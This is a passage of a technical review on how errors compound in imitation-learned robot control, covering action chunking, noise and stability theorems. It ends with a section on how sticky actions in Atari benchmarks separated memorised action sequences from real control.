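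Policies that escape the lower bound also behave differently from one another under noise. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a one-dimensional system that multiplies x by either ρ or −ρ, where the sign is unknown and ρ is now slightly above 1, say 1.05. A policy that alternates between u = 1.05x and u = −1.05x soon makes the right choice, and without noise x then stays at 0. A policy that chooses between the two at random also brings x to 0 eventually.

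With additive noise, the alternating policy keeps the standard deviation at 2.3σ or less after its first right choice, because a right choice follows every wrong one. The random policy can make many wrong choices in a row. Any ten consecutive choices have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being wrong, which would multiply a deviation by about 1,700. Without noise, one right choice permanently stops the growth, but with noise each step adds a new error that later wrong choices can multiply.

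Real systems are rarely linear everywhere, so a control loop may be stable only near the expert's path. A large enough disturbance can then push the system out of the stable region.

### Demonstrations that cover the neighbourhood

The two-systems argument works because the expert never shows what to do when x₁ isn't 0. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning avoids exponential error if the demonstrations are spread out enough. This means that the expert's states at each step after the first must have a probability density that changes gradually, except near the edge of the region they cover, where the states rarely fall. The system must be stable under the expert's control, but it doesn't have to be stable without control. The expert and imitator must also be smooth, bounded and deterministic.

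In the proof, both policies are smooth, so if they differ greatly at one point, they also differ noticeably throughout a small neighbourhood of it. If the demonstrations cover that neighbourhood, the difference shows up in the training error. A small training error then means that, with high probability, the imitator is accurate near the expert's path as well as on it.

Stability then keeps the imitator within a distance r of the path, as long as its commands differ from the expert's by at most (1 − ρ)r/C everywhere within that distance. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1 cm, the imitator's command can differ from the expert's by up to 0.1 cm at every step, and the imitator will still stay within 1 cm of the path.

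The resulting bound grows only linearly with H, but its constants are large. It multiplies the training error by at least

8d²HC²/(1 − ρ)²,

where d is the number of state dimensions. With four dimensions, 50 steps, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that factor is 640,000. The theorem rules out exponential growth under its conditions, but it doesn't provide a practical error estimate for a robot.

A stable expert also tends to remove the spread in states that the theorem requires. If each step multiplies differences between states by 0.9, differences in starting state shrink to 0.5% of their original size after 50 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that, for an expert that follows the same rule at every step, it should be enough for the states pooled across all steps to be spread out. Random disturbances during the demonstrations would renew the spread. In the same example, independent noise with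 standard deviation σ at each step maintains a standard deviation of 2.3σ in the states, however long the episode lasts.

### Noise during demonstrations and noise at deployment

Noise during the demonstrations would let a learner tell systems A and B apart. Once a disturbance makes x₁ nonzero, the expert responds with −1.25x₁ in system A and +0.94x₁ in system B. These responses have opposite signs, so one recorded correction is enough to distinguish the systems. Noise would also push the cart that starts at its mark away from it, so there would be offsets to correct.

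Noise that appears only at deployment gives the learner no such examples, and it takes the imitator to states where nobody has shown it what to do. In the stability argument, the imitator's errors and the motor's errors both disturb the expert's loop, so together they must not exceed (1 − ρ)r/C. Suppose C = 1, ρ = 0.9, and the motor errs by up to 0.2 cm per step and the imitator by up to 0.05 cm. The imitator must then be accurate to within 0.05 cm everywhere within 2.5 cm of the expert's path, compared with 0.5 cm if there were no motor noise. Demonstrations with much less noise than the deployed robot will meet may therefore cover too small a region around the path.

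Noise in both phases has another advantage, which Maran and colleagues prove. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the action both when the expert demonstrates and when the imitator acts, the executed actions in any given state follow two bell curves whose centres differ by the imitator's error. If the error is 1% of σ, the curves overlap by 99.6%, so the random draws can be paired so that the two executed actions are exactly equal 99.6% of the time. Ross and Bagnell's argument then applies again, with m equal to about 0.4 times the error divided by σ.

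In the theorem, the imitator's loss relative to the equally noisy expert is at most the average error times

R/(σ(1 − γ)²),

where R is now the largest reward per step. The average is over the states that the noisy expert visits. Neither the dynamics nor the policies need to be smooth, but the guarantee weakens as σ shrinks. For R = 1, σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 100,000. The bound also leaves out any reward that the expert itself loses to the noise.

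Such data can also come from noise added deliberately. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise to some of the demonstrations can prevent exponential error even when the uncontrolled system is unstable. According to *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), an earlier method, DART, perturbs the expert's actions so that the demonstrations include the resulting states.

### Imitation theory with noisy dynamics

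*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) extends incremental stability to random dynamics. It covers policies that choose from a finite list of actions, as many robot foundation models do, so each continuous action must be rounded to an entry on the list.

Their definition compares two runs with the same random disturbances. If the noise is additive and the system is linear, subtracting one run from the other cancels the noise and leaves only the effect of different commands. The resulting bounds compare the imitator with the expert under the same noise, which separates the error the imitator adds from the damage that noise does to both. The definition also allows a small probability that noise pushes the system out of its stable region.

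For a random expert in a system that is stable everywhere, Cao and Xie bound the loss by a constant times

H · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H² · q,

where q is the average rounding error and δ is again the allowed chance of failure. The bound is polynomial in H despite the noisy dynamics. It requires that a small change in the state cause only a small change in the probability of each action. Gaussian policies whose average action varies smoothly satisfy this, but a deterministic policy generally doesn't.

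They derive a similar bound for policies that don't round their actions. The imitator's own randomness reconciles this with the exponential lower bound. If the expert is deterministic and the imitator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the imitator misses the expert's action by about 0.8s on average. The constant in the bound grows as 1/s, so reducing s doesn't help, and the bound stays of order H², although the largest possible loss is H. If the expert has the same randomness as the imitator, pairing their random draws leaves only the difference between their average actions.

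Imitation can still fail when the dynamics are noisy. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with Gaussian noise, a smooth expert and a learned rounding rule. The rule has a small average error q on the expert's states but still causes a loss of at least a constant times H/|log q|. Reducing q from one in a thousand to one in a million only halves this bound. By the overlap argument, the noise in such an example must be very small or miss some of the directions in which the actions move the state. Rounding each action to the nearest point on a fixed grid avoids this failure because it keeps the error small in every state, including those the expert never visits.

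## Do policies that commit to blocks of actions cope better or worse with noise?

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a block of several actions at a time. The robot executes all or the first part of the block without using new observations, and then the policy predicts another. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* notes that leading systems run open-loop in this way for half a second to a second at a time.

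Policies commit to blocks of actions partly because a robot foundation model may need longer to compute an action than the robot can wait. In one of the robot trials described below, the model took 195 milliseconds per prediction, while the arm needed a command every 100 milliseconds. Blocks also make movements smoother, because consecutive actions come from the same plan. A policy that predicts less often has fewer chances to respond badly to its own earlier errors, but it also can't respond to noise until the block ends.

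### Noise inside a block

Take the earlier system x′ = 1.1x + u + w, in which a deviation x grows by 10% a step without control, and replace 1.1 with a general factor g. If the system starts a block of 8 steps at x = 0 and nothing corrects it, the variance of x at the end of the block is

σ²(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g¹⁴).

The standard deviation is then about 4.1σ when deviations grow by 10% a step (g = 1.1) and 2.1σ when they shrink by 10% a step (g = 0.9). A policy that cancelled each deviation one step later would keep it at σ in both systems. With blocks of 30 steps, it reaches 38σ in the first system and 2.3σ in the second. Long blocks are therefore dangerous in a system that amplifies deviations, but in one that shrinks them, most of the increase in standard deviation occurs in the first ten steps or so.

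This comparison assumes that the policy corrects deviations well when it observes them. As the previous section showed, an imitator's corrections can be worse than none. For example, suppose g = 0.9 and the learned policy responds to a deviation with u = 0.15x, which pushes the wrong way. If it replans at every step, deviations grow by 5% a step. If it instead plans 8 commands at once, starting with 0.15x and making each command 35% smaller than the one before, the deviation it observed at the start of the block shrinks to 67% of its original size by the end. This happens because the system's natural return toward zero outweighs the bad commands.

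The table gives the long-run standard deviation of x. For policies that commit to blocks, this is measured at the end of a block. In the last row, the planned commands again shrink by 35% per step.

| g | Policy's response to a deviation | Replanning at every step | Blocks of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Cancels it (u = −0.9x) | 1.0σ | 2.1σ |
| 0.9 | Pushes the wrong way (u = 0.15x) | grows without limit | 2.8σ |
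| 1.1 | Cancels it (u = −1.1x) | 1.0σ | 4.1σ |
| 1.1 | Corrects too weakly (u = −0.05x) | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Committing to blocks of actions helps only in the second row, where the system recovers by itself and the policy interferes with the recovery. Where the policy's corrections are good, committing to 8 steps doubles or quadruples the spread, and all of the increase is avoidable.

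### The open-loop stability theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that the effect in the second row is general. They consider a system without noise and a deterministic expert whose action depends only on the current state. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The real system is incrementally stable without feedback, with constants C and ρ as defined in the previous section.
- The command of any policy under consideration changes by at most L times as much as the state does.
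- The learned blocks are the commands that some policy would give in some simulated system, and that policy and simulated system together are also incrementally stable. The simulated system doesn't have to resemble the real one.

If the robot executes blocks of length ℓ, with

ℓ > log(a polynomial in L and C) / log(1/ρ),

then the imitator's trajectory error is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states. The trajectory error adds up the squared differences between the imitator's and the expert's states and actions, with a cap of 1 per step. The constant doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

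To see why, compare two runs whose states differ by D at the start of a block. By the third assumption, their commands at step k of the block differ by at most LCρᵏ⁻¹D. Putting this into the stability formula limits the difference at the end of the block to

(Cρˡ + C²Lℓρˡ⁻¹)D, where the exponent l is the block length ℓ.

If the block is long enough, the expression in brackets is below 1 and differences shrink from block to block. With C = L = 1, this takes 3 steps for ρ = 0.5, 35 steps for ρ = 0.9 and about 645 steps for ρ = 0.99. Shorter blocks may also work. In the example with the wrong-way policy, where ρ = 0.9 but L is only 0.15, 4 steps are enough.

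The theorem doesn't contradict the lower bounds for smooth imitators, because those bounds apply to policies without memory, and a policy partway through a block is following an earlier plan. For the same reason, the protection depends on how many actions the robot executes before replanning, so a policy that predicts long blocks but replans after every action gets none.

The theorem is about the policy's own errors, but it also implies that a disturbance of limited size at every step causes only a limited deviation, because the system and the chunked policy together are incrementally stable, at the slower rate √ρ. The deviation may still be larger than with replanning, as in the first row of the table.

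Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on Tool Hang, a simulated assembly task in which a robot arm must make a precise insertion. They recorded 100 runs of a deterministic expert that observed the full state, trained policies to predict blocks of various lengths, and varied how much of each block the arm executed. Executing slightly longer blocks raised the success rate considerably, but predicting longer blocks had little lasting effect. Committing to blocks of actions severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without the built-in position controller that stabilises the arm.

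### Do errors shrink during a block?

The theorem applies to a robot arm only if the arm reduces errors without feedback. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) checked this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting a block, making coffee and opening a drawer.

Goyal added a random error to the part of one action that moves the hand, repeated this at many states, and measured how far the disturbed run departed from an undisturbed one. The typical error was as large as the policy's prediction error on demonstrations it hadn't trained on. In the open-loop test, the simulator replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy replanned at every step in both runs.

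Many of these policies choose actions partly at random, so two closed-loop runs would diverge even without the added error. Goyal therefore gave the policy the same random draws in both runs of a pair, so that any difference between them comes from the added error.

If an error grows or shrinks by a constant factor per step, the logarithm of the distance between the runs follows a straight line. Goyal fitted such a line,

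log(distance after j steps) ≈ α + λj,

to each of eight disturbed runs per state and averaged the slopes. The average slope λ corresponds to log ρ, so a negative λ means that errors shrink. A state counts as stable or unstable only if λ passes two thresholds. It must imply at least a halving or doubling of the distance over the fitting window, and it must be at least 2.365 standard errors from zero. All other states are unresolved.

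The table shows the open-loop results for states from the demonstrations in five of the tasks, as percentages.

| Task | Stable (24 steps) | Unresolved | Unstable | Stable (8 steps) | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Tool Hang | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Making coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
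| Opening a cabinet | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 74.4 |
| Turning on a tap | 1.0 | 92.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 14.2 | 84.5 |

Stable states were rare in all twelve tasks. At most 5.5% of the states in any task were stable over 24 steps, and at most 6.8% over 8 steps, whether the states came from demonstrations or the policies reached them themselves. Loosening the first threshold to a 1.5-fold change raised the maximum only to 12.5%.

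The share of unstable states depends heavily on the window length. Errors typically grow quickly in the first few steps and then level off, so a short window captures mostly growth. Over 24 steps, most states are unresolved because the change is small, not because the measurement is imprecise. In the four robomimic benchmark tasks, the median slope for demonstration states was between 0.009 and 0.026, so a typical error grew by 24% to 87% over the 24 steps.

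Some of the early growth in distance may occur simply because the arm takes several steps to carry out a command and is still moving towards the wrong position. The levelling off would also be expected if commands specify movements relative to the arm's current position, because a 1 cm error would then leave the arm about 1 cm off for the rest of the block. With absolute target positions, the next correct command would bring it back.

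Whatever their cause, these results suggest that the theorem doesn't explain why short blocks work. Incremental stability allows errors to grow only temporarily, and Goyal's measurements can't rule out a slow decline after step 24. But if the decline is slow, ρ is close to 1, and the block length that guarantees stability may be hundreds of steps. The diffusion policies in these tests used blocks of 8. Goyal also found that growth rates varied widely between states of the same task, so a single ρ describes an arm poorly.

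Replanning did little better. With the same thresholds, only 3 to 88 states per task were stable under closed-loop control. Replanning made errors shrink in almost none of the states where they had grown in the open-loop test, though many of those states became unresolved. For the diffusion policies, some of that shift could come from the measurement, because Goyal fitted the open-loop slopes over 8 steps and the closed-loop slopes over 24. The policies had learned only from ordinary demonstrations, which include few examples of recovery.

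These measurements suggest that many current policies fit neither of the favourable cases in the earlier table, because the arm doesn't reliably recover from an error by itself and the policy doesn't reliably correct it. The measurements cover one error at a time, so they don't show how errors from successive steps or blocks add up, or how often the robot fails as a result. They also don't show which block length is best.

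Goyal also trained networks to predict, from camera images and joint readings, whether a state was stable or unstable in the open-loop test. Given a random stable state and a random unstable one from demonstrations and policy runs, a network identified the unstable one 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. A robot might therefore be able to shorten its blocks of actions where errors are likely to grow.

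### Switching blocks partway through

Some methods keep long blocks but change how the robot chooses or executes them. Two earlier ones try to keep consecutive blocks consistent. Real-time chunking generates each new block so that its beginning agrees with the part of the old block already under way. Bidirectional decoding samples several blocks and picks one that continues the previous block well and differs from what a weaker version of the policy would do. Neither method changes a block in response to noise once the robot has started executing it.

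*DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for responding to noise partway through a block. The policy samples several candidate blocks from the same observation, and a small separate network predicts the sequence of states that would follow from each. At every step, the program compares the robot's latest observation with the states predicted for that step, and the robot takes its next action from the block with the closest match. If noise has pushed the arm to the left, for example, a block that was meant to pass further left may now fit better. The comparison takes a few milliseconds, so it can run at every step even when the policy can't.

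Chen and colleagues tested this on twelve tasks in Kinetix, a set of 2D physics games. They trained one type of chunked policy by imitation and added Gaussian noise to every executed action. The comparison methods were plain execution of each block, real-time chunking, bidirectional decoding with 10 samples, and adaptive chunking, which keeps computing new blocks and switches when the new actions differ enough from the old ones.

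At low noise, DREAM-Chunk, real-time chunking and bidirectional decoding all improved on plain execution by similar amounts. As the noise increased, DREAM-Chunk's lead over the others grew, especially with more candidate blocks. The lead was clearest when the robot executed medium or long blocks. All the methods faced the same noise, so DREAM-Chunk's lead shows the minimum loss that the others could have avoided. Adaptive chunking often performed about as well as replanning at every step, probably because it switched so often.

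More candidates helped much less when the demonstrations contained few corrections. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of correction by training the experts under different levels of noise before recording them. With test noise of σ = 0.3, extra candidates brought large gains if the experts had trained under strong noise, but small gains if they had trained at σ = 0.1. DREAM-Chunk can only select from what the policy already produces, so it cannot help a policy that has never learned to recover. It also depends on the quality of the predictions. When the predictor reused the policy's own encoding of its observations, the results fell towards those of switching between blocks at random.

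Chen and colleagues also derive a rough condition for when a long block with switching beats a shorter block without it. Let p be the chance that a candidate contains a suitable correction, N the number of candidates and r the chance that the matching step finds a suitable candidate if there is one. If noise rarely makes the planned action unsuitable, switching within a block of length L beats a plain block of length S when

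r · [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] > 1 − S/L.

If each of 10 candidates independently has a 10% chance of being suitable, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. Switching within a block of 10 steps then beats plain blocks of 5 steps if the matching succeeds more than 77% of the time. To beat replanning at every step, the combined chance that a suitable candidate exists and the matching succeeds would have to exceed 90%, which takes at least 22 candidates even if the matching never fails.

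In this analysis, an action is suitable if it is close to what the policy would choose after replanning. That standard makes sense only if the policy replans well. If its corrections are as unreliable as Goyal's closed-loop results suggest, an action can be close to the one the policy would choose and still make the deviation worse.

### Robot trials

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 trials per method on each of four real-robot tasks. The first three tasks in the table used 10 candidate blocks and the SO-101, a cheap arm with imprecise motors. The fourth used 5 candidate blocks and a precise Franka arm, and a person moved the target before the arm could insert the can.

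| Task | Source of randomness | Plain blocks | DREAM-Chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug and insert a USB connector | Motor error | 75% | 95% |
| Catch and place a rolling object | Unknown speed, motor error | 60% | 80% |
| Pick up and insert a toy block | Motor error | 35% | 45% |
| Insert a can into a moved target | Outside disturbance | 10% | 65% |

On the cheap arm, the differences are two to four trials out of 20, which chance could easily produce in any one task. The difference in the can task is too large for that, but the disturbance explains only part of it. Of the 18 failures with plain blocks, 9 came when the arm failed to pick up the can, which never happened with DREAM-Chunk. DREAM-Chunk still did much better among the trials that reached the insertion, succeeding in 13 of 20, compared with 2 of 11 for plain blocks.

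The robot trials compared DREAM-Chunk only with plain blocks of the same length (one second of movement in the can task), so they don't show whether shorter plain blocks would have worked as well. The corrections were smaller than Chen and colleagues had expected. The sampled blocks were mostly slight variations on the same movement, and the robot rarely switched to a different strategy.

Extra candidates also take longer to compute. Computing 5 blocks for the can task took 635 milliseconds instead of 195, and the arm visibly paused. A remote computer could generate more blocks in parallel but added about a second of communication delay. With 10, 15 and 20 candidates, the remote setup succeeded 40%, 30% and 35% of the time. These rates were better than with plain blocks on the local computer, but worse than with DREAM-Chunk using 5 local candidates.

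### How luck inflates the value of a block

The policies discussed so far learned by imitation. Blocks cause a different problem in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm may estimate the value of a whole block instead of a single action. This lets information about a distant reward reach earlier states in fewer updates. But *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that when outcomes are random, the estimates can credit a block for good luck, much as return-conditioned learning does.

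Suppose a robot waits for one step while a ball rolls left or right at random, and earns a reward of 1 if it then moves to the same side. The policy that produced the log watched the ball and always followed it, so both "wait, go left" and "wait, go right" earned 1 every time they appear in the log, and the algorithm gives both blocks a value of 1. But a robot that commits to either block in advance succeeds only half the time. The second action in each logged block depended on which way the ball rolled, which the robot won't know when it chooses the block.

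The error can also make the learner prefer a bad option. Suppose a corridor leads to the goal 90% of the time, while a door to the goal is unlocked 10% of the time. The logging policy sometimes walked to the door, pushed it if it was unlocked and waited if it was locked. The block "walk to the door, push" therefore succeeded every time it appeared in the log. Its estimated value is 1, compared with 0.9 for the corridor, but its true value is 0.1. Ordinary dynamic programming, which values one action at a time, would average over the locked and unlocked cases and choose the corridor.

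Estimated values can also be too low. If a driver brakes only when the car is already skidding, every "steer, brake" block in the log includes a skid, so the block looks worse than it is.

Li and colleagues measure the problem by imagining that the robot replays the logged blocks without looking. Let d be the largest difference this makes to the probabilities of the states and actions at any later step of the block. If blocks have length h, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor, the error in the estimated value of the cloned block policy is at most

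γd / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − d)γʰ)].

For γ = 0.99, h = 5 and d = 0.01, the error can reach 17, where the largest possible value is 100. Li and colleagues prove that errors of exactly this size can occur in either direction.

This bound covers a policy that copies the blocks in the log. Choosing the block with the highest estimated value is riskier because d is an average over all blocks, so a rare lucky block hardly affects it. In the worst case, the chosen policy can lose almost half of the largest possible value even when d is tiny. If the log includes the optimal policy's blocks, and the limit d also holds separately for every block in the log and for data from an optimal policy, the loss in the same example is at most 46, and this bound is also tight. The per-block limit rules out blocks like "walk to the door, push", whose logged outcomes are very different from what happens when the robot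 executes them blindly.

One remedy is to estimate the value of long blocks but execute only the first action and then replan. In the ball example, this raises the success rate from 50% to 100%, because the robot waits and then follows the ball. It doesn't help in the door example, because the robot still walks to the door first and replanning can't unlock it. Li and colleagues' guarantee for this remedy therefore needs further conditions. One of them limits how much outcomes can vary after the same first action within each source of data.

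Their algorithm builds on this remedy. It learns values for long blocks, then trains a second network to estimate the highest value each short block could have under any continuation. The policy only has to produce the short block. The table shows success rates on three of the six simulated tasks in their main comparison.

| Method | Stacking four cubes | Humanoid in a giant maze | 4×5 button puzzle |
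|---|---|---|---|
| Values and executes full blocks | 35% | 48% | 20% |
| Same, but executes only part of each block | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Decoupled Q-chunking | 92% | 92% | 96% |

Executing less of each block helped in all three tasks, but learning to predict only short blocks helped much more in two of them. Li and colleagues didn't vary the noise in these tests, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain comes from reacting better to random events. Taking the best continuation is also optimistic, and in the door example it would preserve the error.

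Blocks may still be useful when the logged actions are noisy. Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, studied a method that learns to predict which goals a robot will reach after a given action. On button puzzles with noisy logs, giving the method three actions instead of one raised its average success rate from 9% to 34%. With cleaner logs, the rate was 29% with one action and 28% with three. A sequence of noisy actions reveals more about where the robot is heading than a single one does.

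### Long blocks as a substitute for memory

Long blocks work well in practice, which is puzzling if they make policies perform worse under noise and arms rarely recover by themselves. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* argues that long blocks mainly make up for missing memory. Most imitation policies observe only the last one or two camera frames, while the people they imitate remember what they have been doing.

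For example, a person may pause for a second before grasping a part. The last two frames look the same throughout the pause, so they don't show how long it has lasted, and a policy that replans constantly may never move. A policy that predicts a whole block of actions can include the end of the pause in that block. The same problem arises when a person lines up a part several times before inserting it. In the paper's simulations, policies that replanned often kept repeating the alignment until time ran out.

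The main experiment used a simulated furniture assembly task with two scripted experts. One expert chose its actions from the last two states, which the policy could also observe. The other added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignments. The policies always predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many the robot executed before replanning. Replanning after every action worked best with the first expert, while medium-length blocks worked best with the second expert and with human demonstrations. Three other tasks showed the same difference between scripted and human demonstrations.

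The researchers then gave the policies more memory. With 200 human demonstrations of the assembly task, the best number of actions to execute at a time fell from 6 with two frames of memory to 1 or 2 with 16 or 20 frames. With 1,000 demonstrations from the second scripted expert, the best policies had 12 to 20 frames of memory, executed fewer than 4 actions at a time and succeeded 93.2% of the time. This was a modest gain over the best policy with two frames, which executed 6 actions at a time and succeeded 90.6% of the time. In two tasks with real robots, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a tight bag, increasing the memory from 2 to 8 frames lowered the best number of actions from 8 to 2 and raised the success rate.

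Compounding error had a smaller effect in these tests. With only 100 demonstrations, executing 4 actions at a time was best even for the first expert, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account, but that advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Adding 120 expert corrections of the policy's failures hardly changed the best block length. The paper suggests that the Tool Hang result may reflect the small amount of training data. Another possible cause is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, because keeping only its successful runs can make its actions appear to depend on the past even if they don't.

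The stability theorem still matters, although the case for memory is convincing for policies trained on plenty of human demonstrations. The theorem concerns how errors spread once they occur, and long memory exposes a policy to more unfamiliar inputs on which it can make errors. With 200 demonstrations from the second scripted expert, policies with long memory still did poorly when they executed fewer than 4 actions at a time.

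The experiments also didn't vary action noise, so the results don't show how much noise makes short blocks better for a policy with little memory. Even without added noise, policies that learned from the first expert did best when they replanned at or near every step. Those tasks had no moving targets or outside disturbances, but the policies still made enough execution errors for feedback to help. More action noise would normally increase the advantage of frequent replanning, if the policy has learned to correct the deviations that the noise causes.

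## How did Atari tests separate memorised play from real control?

The longest block of actions a policy could commit to is a whole episode, played without looking at the screen. For several years, such fixed sequences could do well on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), one of the main tests in reinforcement learning. The ALE lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2015) describe it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a platform for developing general-purpose AI.

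### Games without chance

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so games had to calculate any events meant to seem unpredictable. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain that games usually step through a fixed sequence of numbers, one per frame, starting at the title screen. People take varying amounts of time to press start, so play begins at a different point in the sequence each time. But a program that presses the same buttons on the same frames gets the same "random" numbers every time. The original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) also started every episode of a game in the same state, so a given list of actions always led to the same score.

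Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, showed how rarely a program needed to react. They evolved small neural networks to play six games and varied how long the networks held each action. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots and dodges enemies, the best networks chose an action only once every three seconds. They scored 2,258, compared with 1,705 for an early version of DQN. The comparison favours the evolved networks because their score comes from the best episode in each run.

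Braylan and colleagues think that holding each action for many frames helped the networks link distant events and try more varied behaviour. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* cites the same work as evidence that programs can memorise a good sequence of actions. Scores from a deterministic game aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a network that reacts to the screen can earn the same score as one that has learned a fixed routine.

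### The Brute

Some of the ALE's developers wrote an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this determinism openly. It stores all its past play in a tree, where each node is a history, meaning the full list of actions and screens since the start of the episode. It then repeats three steps:

1. From the start of the game, it takes the action with the highest estimated value at each node. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, and it does so less often at nodes it has visited many times.
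2. Once it leaves the part of the tree it knows, all actions have the same value, so it plays at random until the episode ends.
3. It works backwards through the episode and updates the value of each action a after each history h.

The update is

Q(h, a) = r + max Q(h′, b), with the maximum taken over the next action b,

where r is the reward, h′ is the resulting history, and untried actions have a value of minus infinity. This is dynamic programming without the average over next states, since in a deterministic game one trial reveals what an action does. Q is then the highest score the Brute has ever obtained from that point onwards. In effect, it replays its best episode so far and looks for small improvements. It can't apply anything it learns to another history, even if the two histories differ by a single pixel.

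According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

### A memorising agent under noise

Hausknecht and Stone tested what noise does to a memorised routine. They compared two agents whose networks came from the same evolutionary method. The first, memorizing-NEAT, evolved in fully deterministic games. The second, randomized-NEAT, evolved with a 0.5% chance per frame of a random action, or about one every three seconds. They ran both in 61 games with three kinds of noise:

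- **Random starts.** The game begins with between 0 and 499 frames in which the player does nothing.
- **Random actions.** Each frame, a random action replaces the chosen one with probability ε.
- **Repeated actions.** Each frame, the last action continues for an extra frame with probability ε.

Without noise, memorizing-NEAT scored higher than randomized-NEAT. Random actions drastically reduced its scores, even at ε = 0.5%, and repeated actions were just as damaging. Randomized-NEAT lost very little when actions repeated, but random starts greatly reduced its scores. Hausknecht and Stone wanted noise that would expose memorisation without penalising agents that could cope with randomness, and repeated actions came closest to doing this. They evaluated each agent only once per setting. They also combined all the games into one normalised score, so the results don't show the size of the losses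 in any particular game.

### Sticky actions

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposed sticky actions as a standard. With sticky actions, the game repeats the previously executed action with probability p instead of carrying out the new command. The recommended p is 25%.

The sticky-action design had three aims. The executed action should depend only on the current command and the previous executed action, so that the noise adds as little hidden memory as possible. Programs that don't rely on determinism should score about as well as before. The noise should also be easy to add without changing the console emulator. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) adds that sticky actions somewhat resemble a human player's imperfect timing.

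The disturbance is smaller than a 25% error rate suggests. If a policy switches to a new action and keeps commanding it, the probability that the switch takes effect k frames late is pᵏ(1 − p), where p is the error rate. (The formula in the paper has p and 1 − p swapped.) At p = 25%, the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. When each command lasts five frames, as in the paper's experiments, only about one command in a thousand never takes effect.

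Even so, these delays quickly make the Brute's records useless. If it plays the same commands twice, each change of action has a (1 − p)/(1 + p), or 60%, chance of taking effect after the same delay both times. After ten changes, which can take less than a second, the chance that every delay matched is 0.6%. A different delay usually changes the screen, which puts the Brute in a history it has never seen. The Brute averages over the outcomes it has recorded, but most histories occur only once, so it treats a lucky outcome as certain.

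### The 2017 experiment

The researchers trained the Brute and two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features estimates values from the positions of coloured shapes on the screen. The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, no noise | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
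|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute beat both learning algorithms in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it came last in every game and lost between 62% and 100% of its score. DQN's largest loss was 11%, in Asterix, and its score in Space Invaders was unchanged within the margin of error.

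Sarsa's losses were larger. In Space Invaders its score fell 19%, far more than chance would explain with 24 runs per setting. The paper still describes the Brute as the only algorithm that sticky actions affected substantially. Sarsa may have relied on determinism to some extent, or the noise may have made the game harder for any player. The scores can't separate these explanations because nobody knows the best possible score under the noise.

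The agents in the sticky columns trained with sticky actions from the start, so each pair of columns compares two different policies. The experiment therefore also doesn't measure how a policy trained without noise copes when noise appears. DQN learned about equally well in both settings, but a DQN network trained without noise might still have depended on exact timing. Hausknecht and Stone's test of memorizing-NEAT comes closer to measuring robustness, because the same agent played with and without noise.

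### What the alternatives miss

Researchers had already tried several other ways to make Atari games less predictable. The table lists drawbacks of these methods, all from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* except one drawback of repeated actions, which Hausknecht and Stone note.

| Method | What varies | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No-ops (up to 30 frames of doing nothing) | The starting moment | The game is deterministic afterwards, and Freeway doesn't change at all |
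| Human starts | The starting position, taken from a person's game | The game is deterministic afterwards, and scores from different starts aren't comparable |
| Random frame skip | How long each action lasts | Every action still begins exactly on time, and the policy can't react until it ends |
| Random actions | The action itself | One wrong move near a hazard can ruin good play |
| Communication delays | When commands arrive | Results depend on the hardware, and a fast connection makes the game deterministic again |
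| Sticky actions | When a change of action takes effect | A policy that never changes its action is unaffected |

The Brute still does well with the first two methods. Beginning each game with 0 to 30 no-ops gives only 31 possible starts, so a program can memorise an action sequence for each one.

Sticky actions don't expose every fixed plan either. The successes of the open-loop planner GORP showed that a plan made in advance is good enough in some games because small delays don't matter there.

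### Go-Explore

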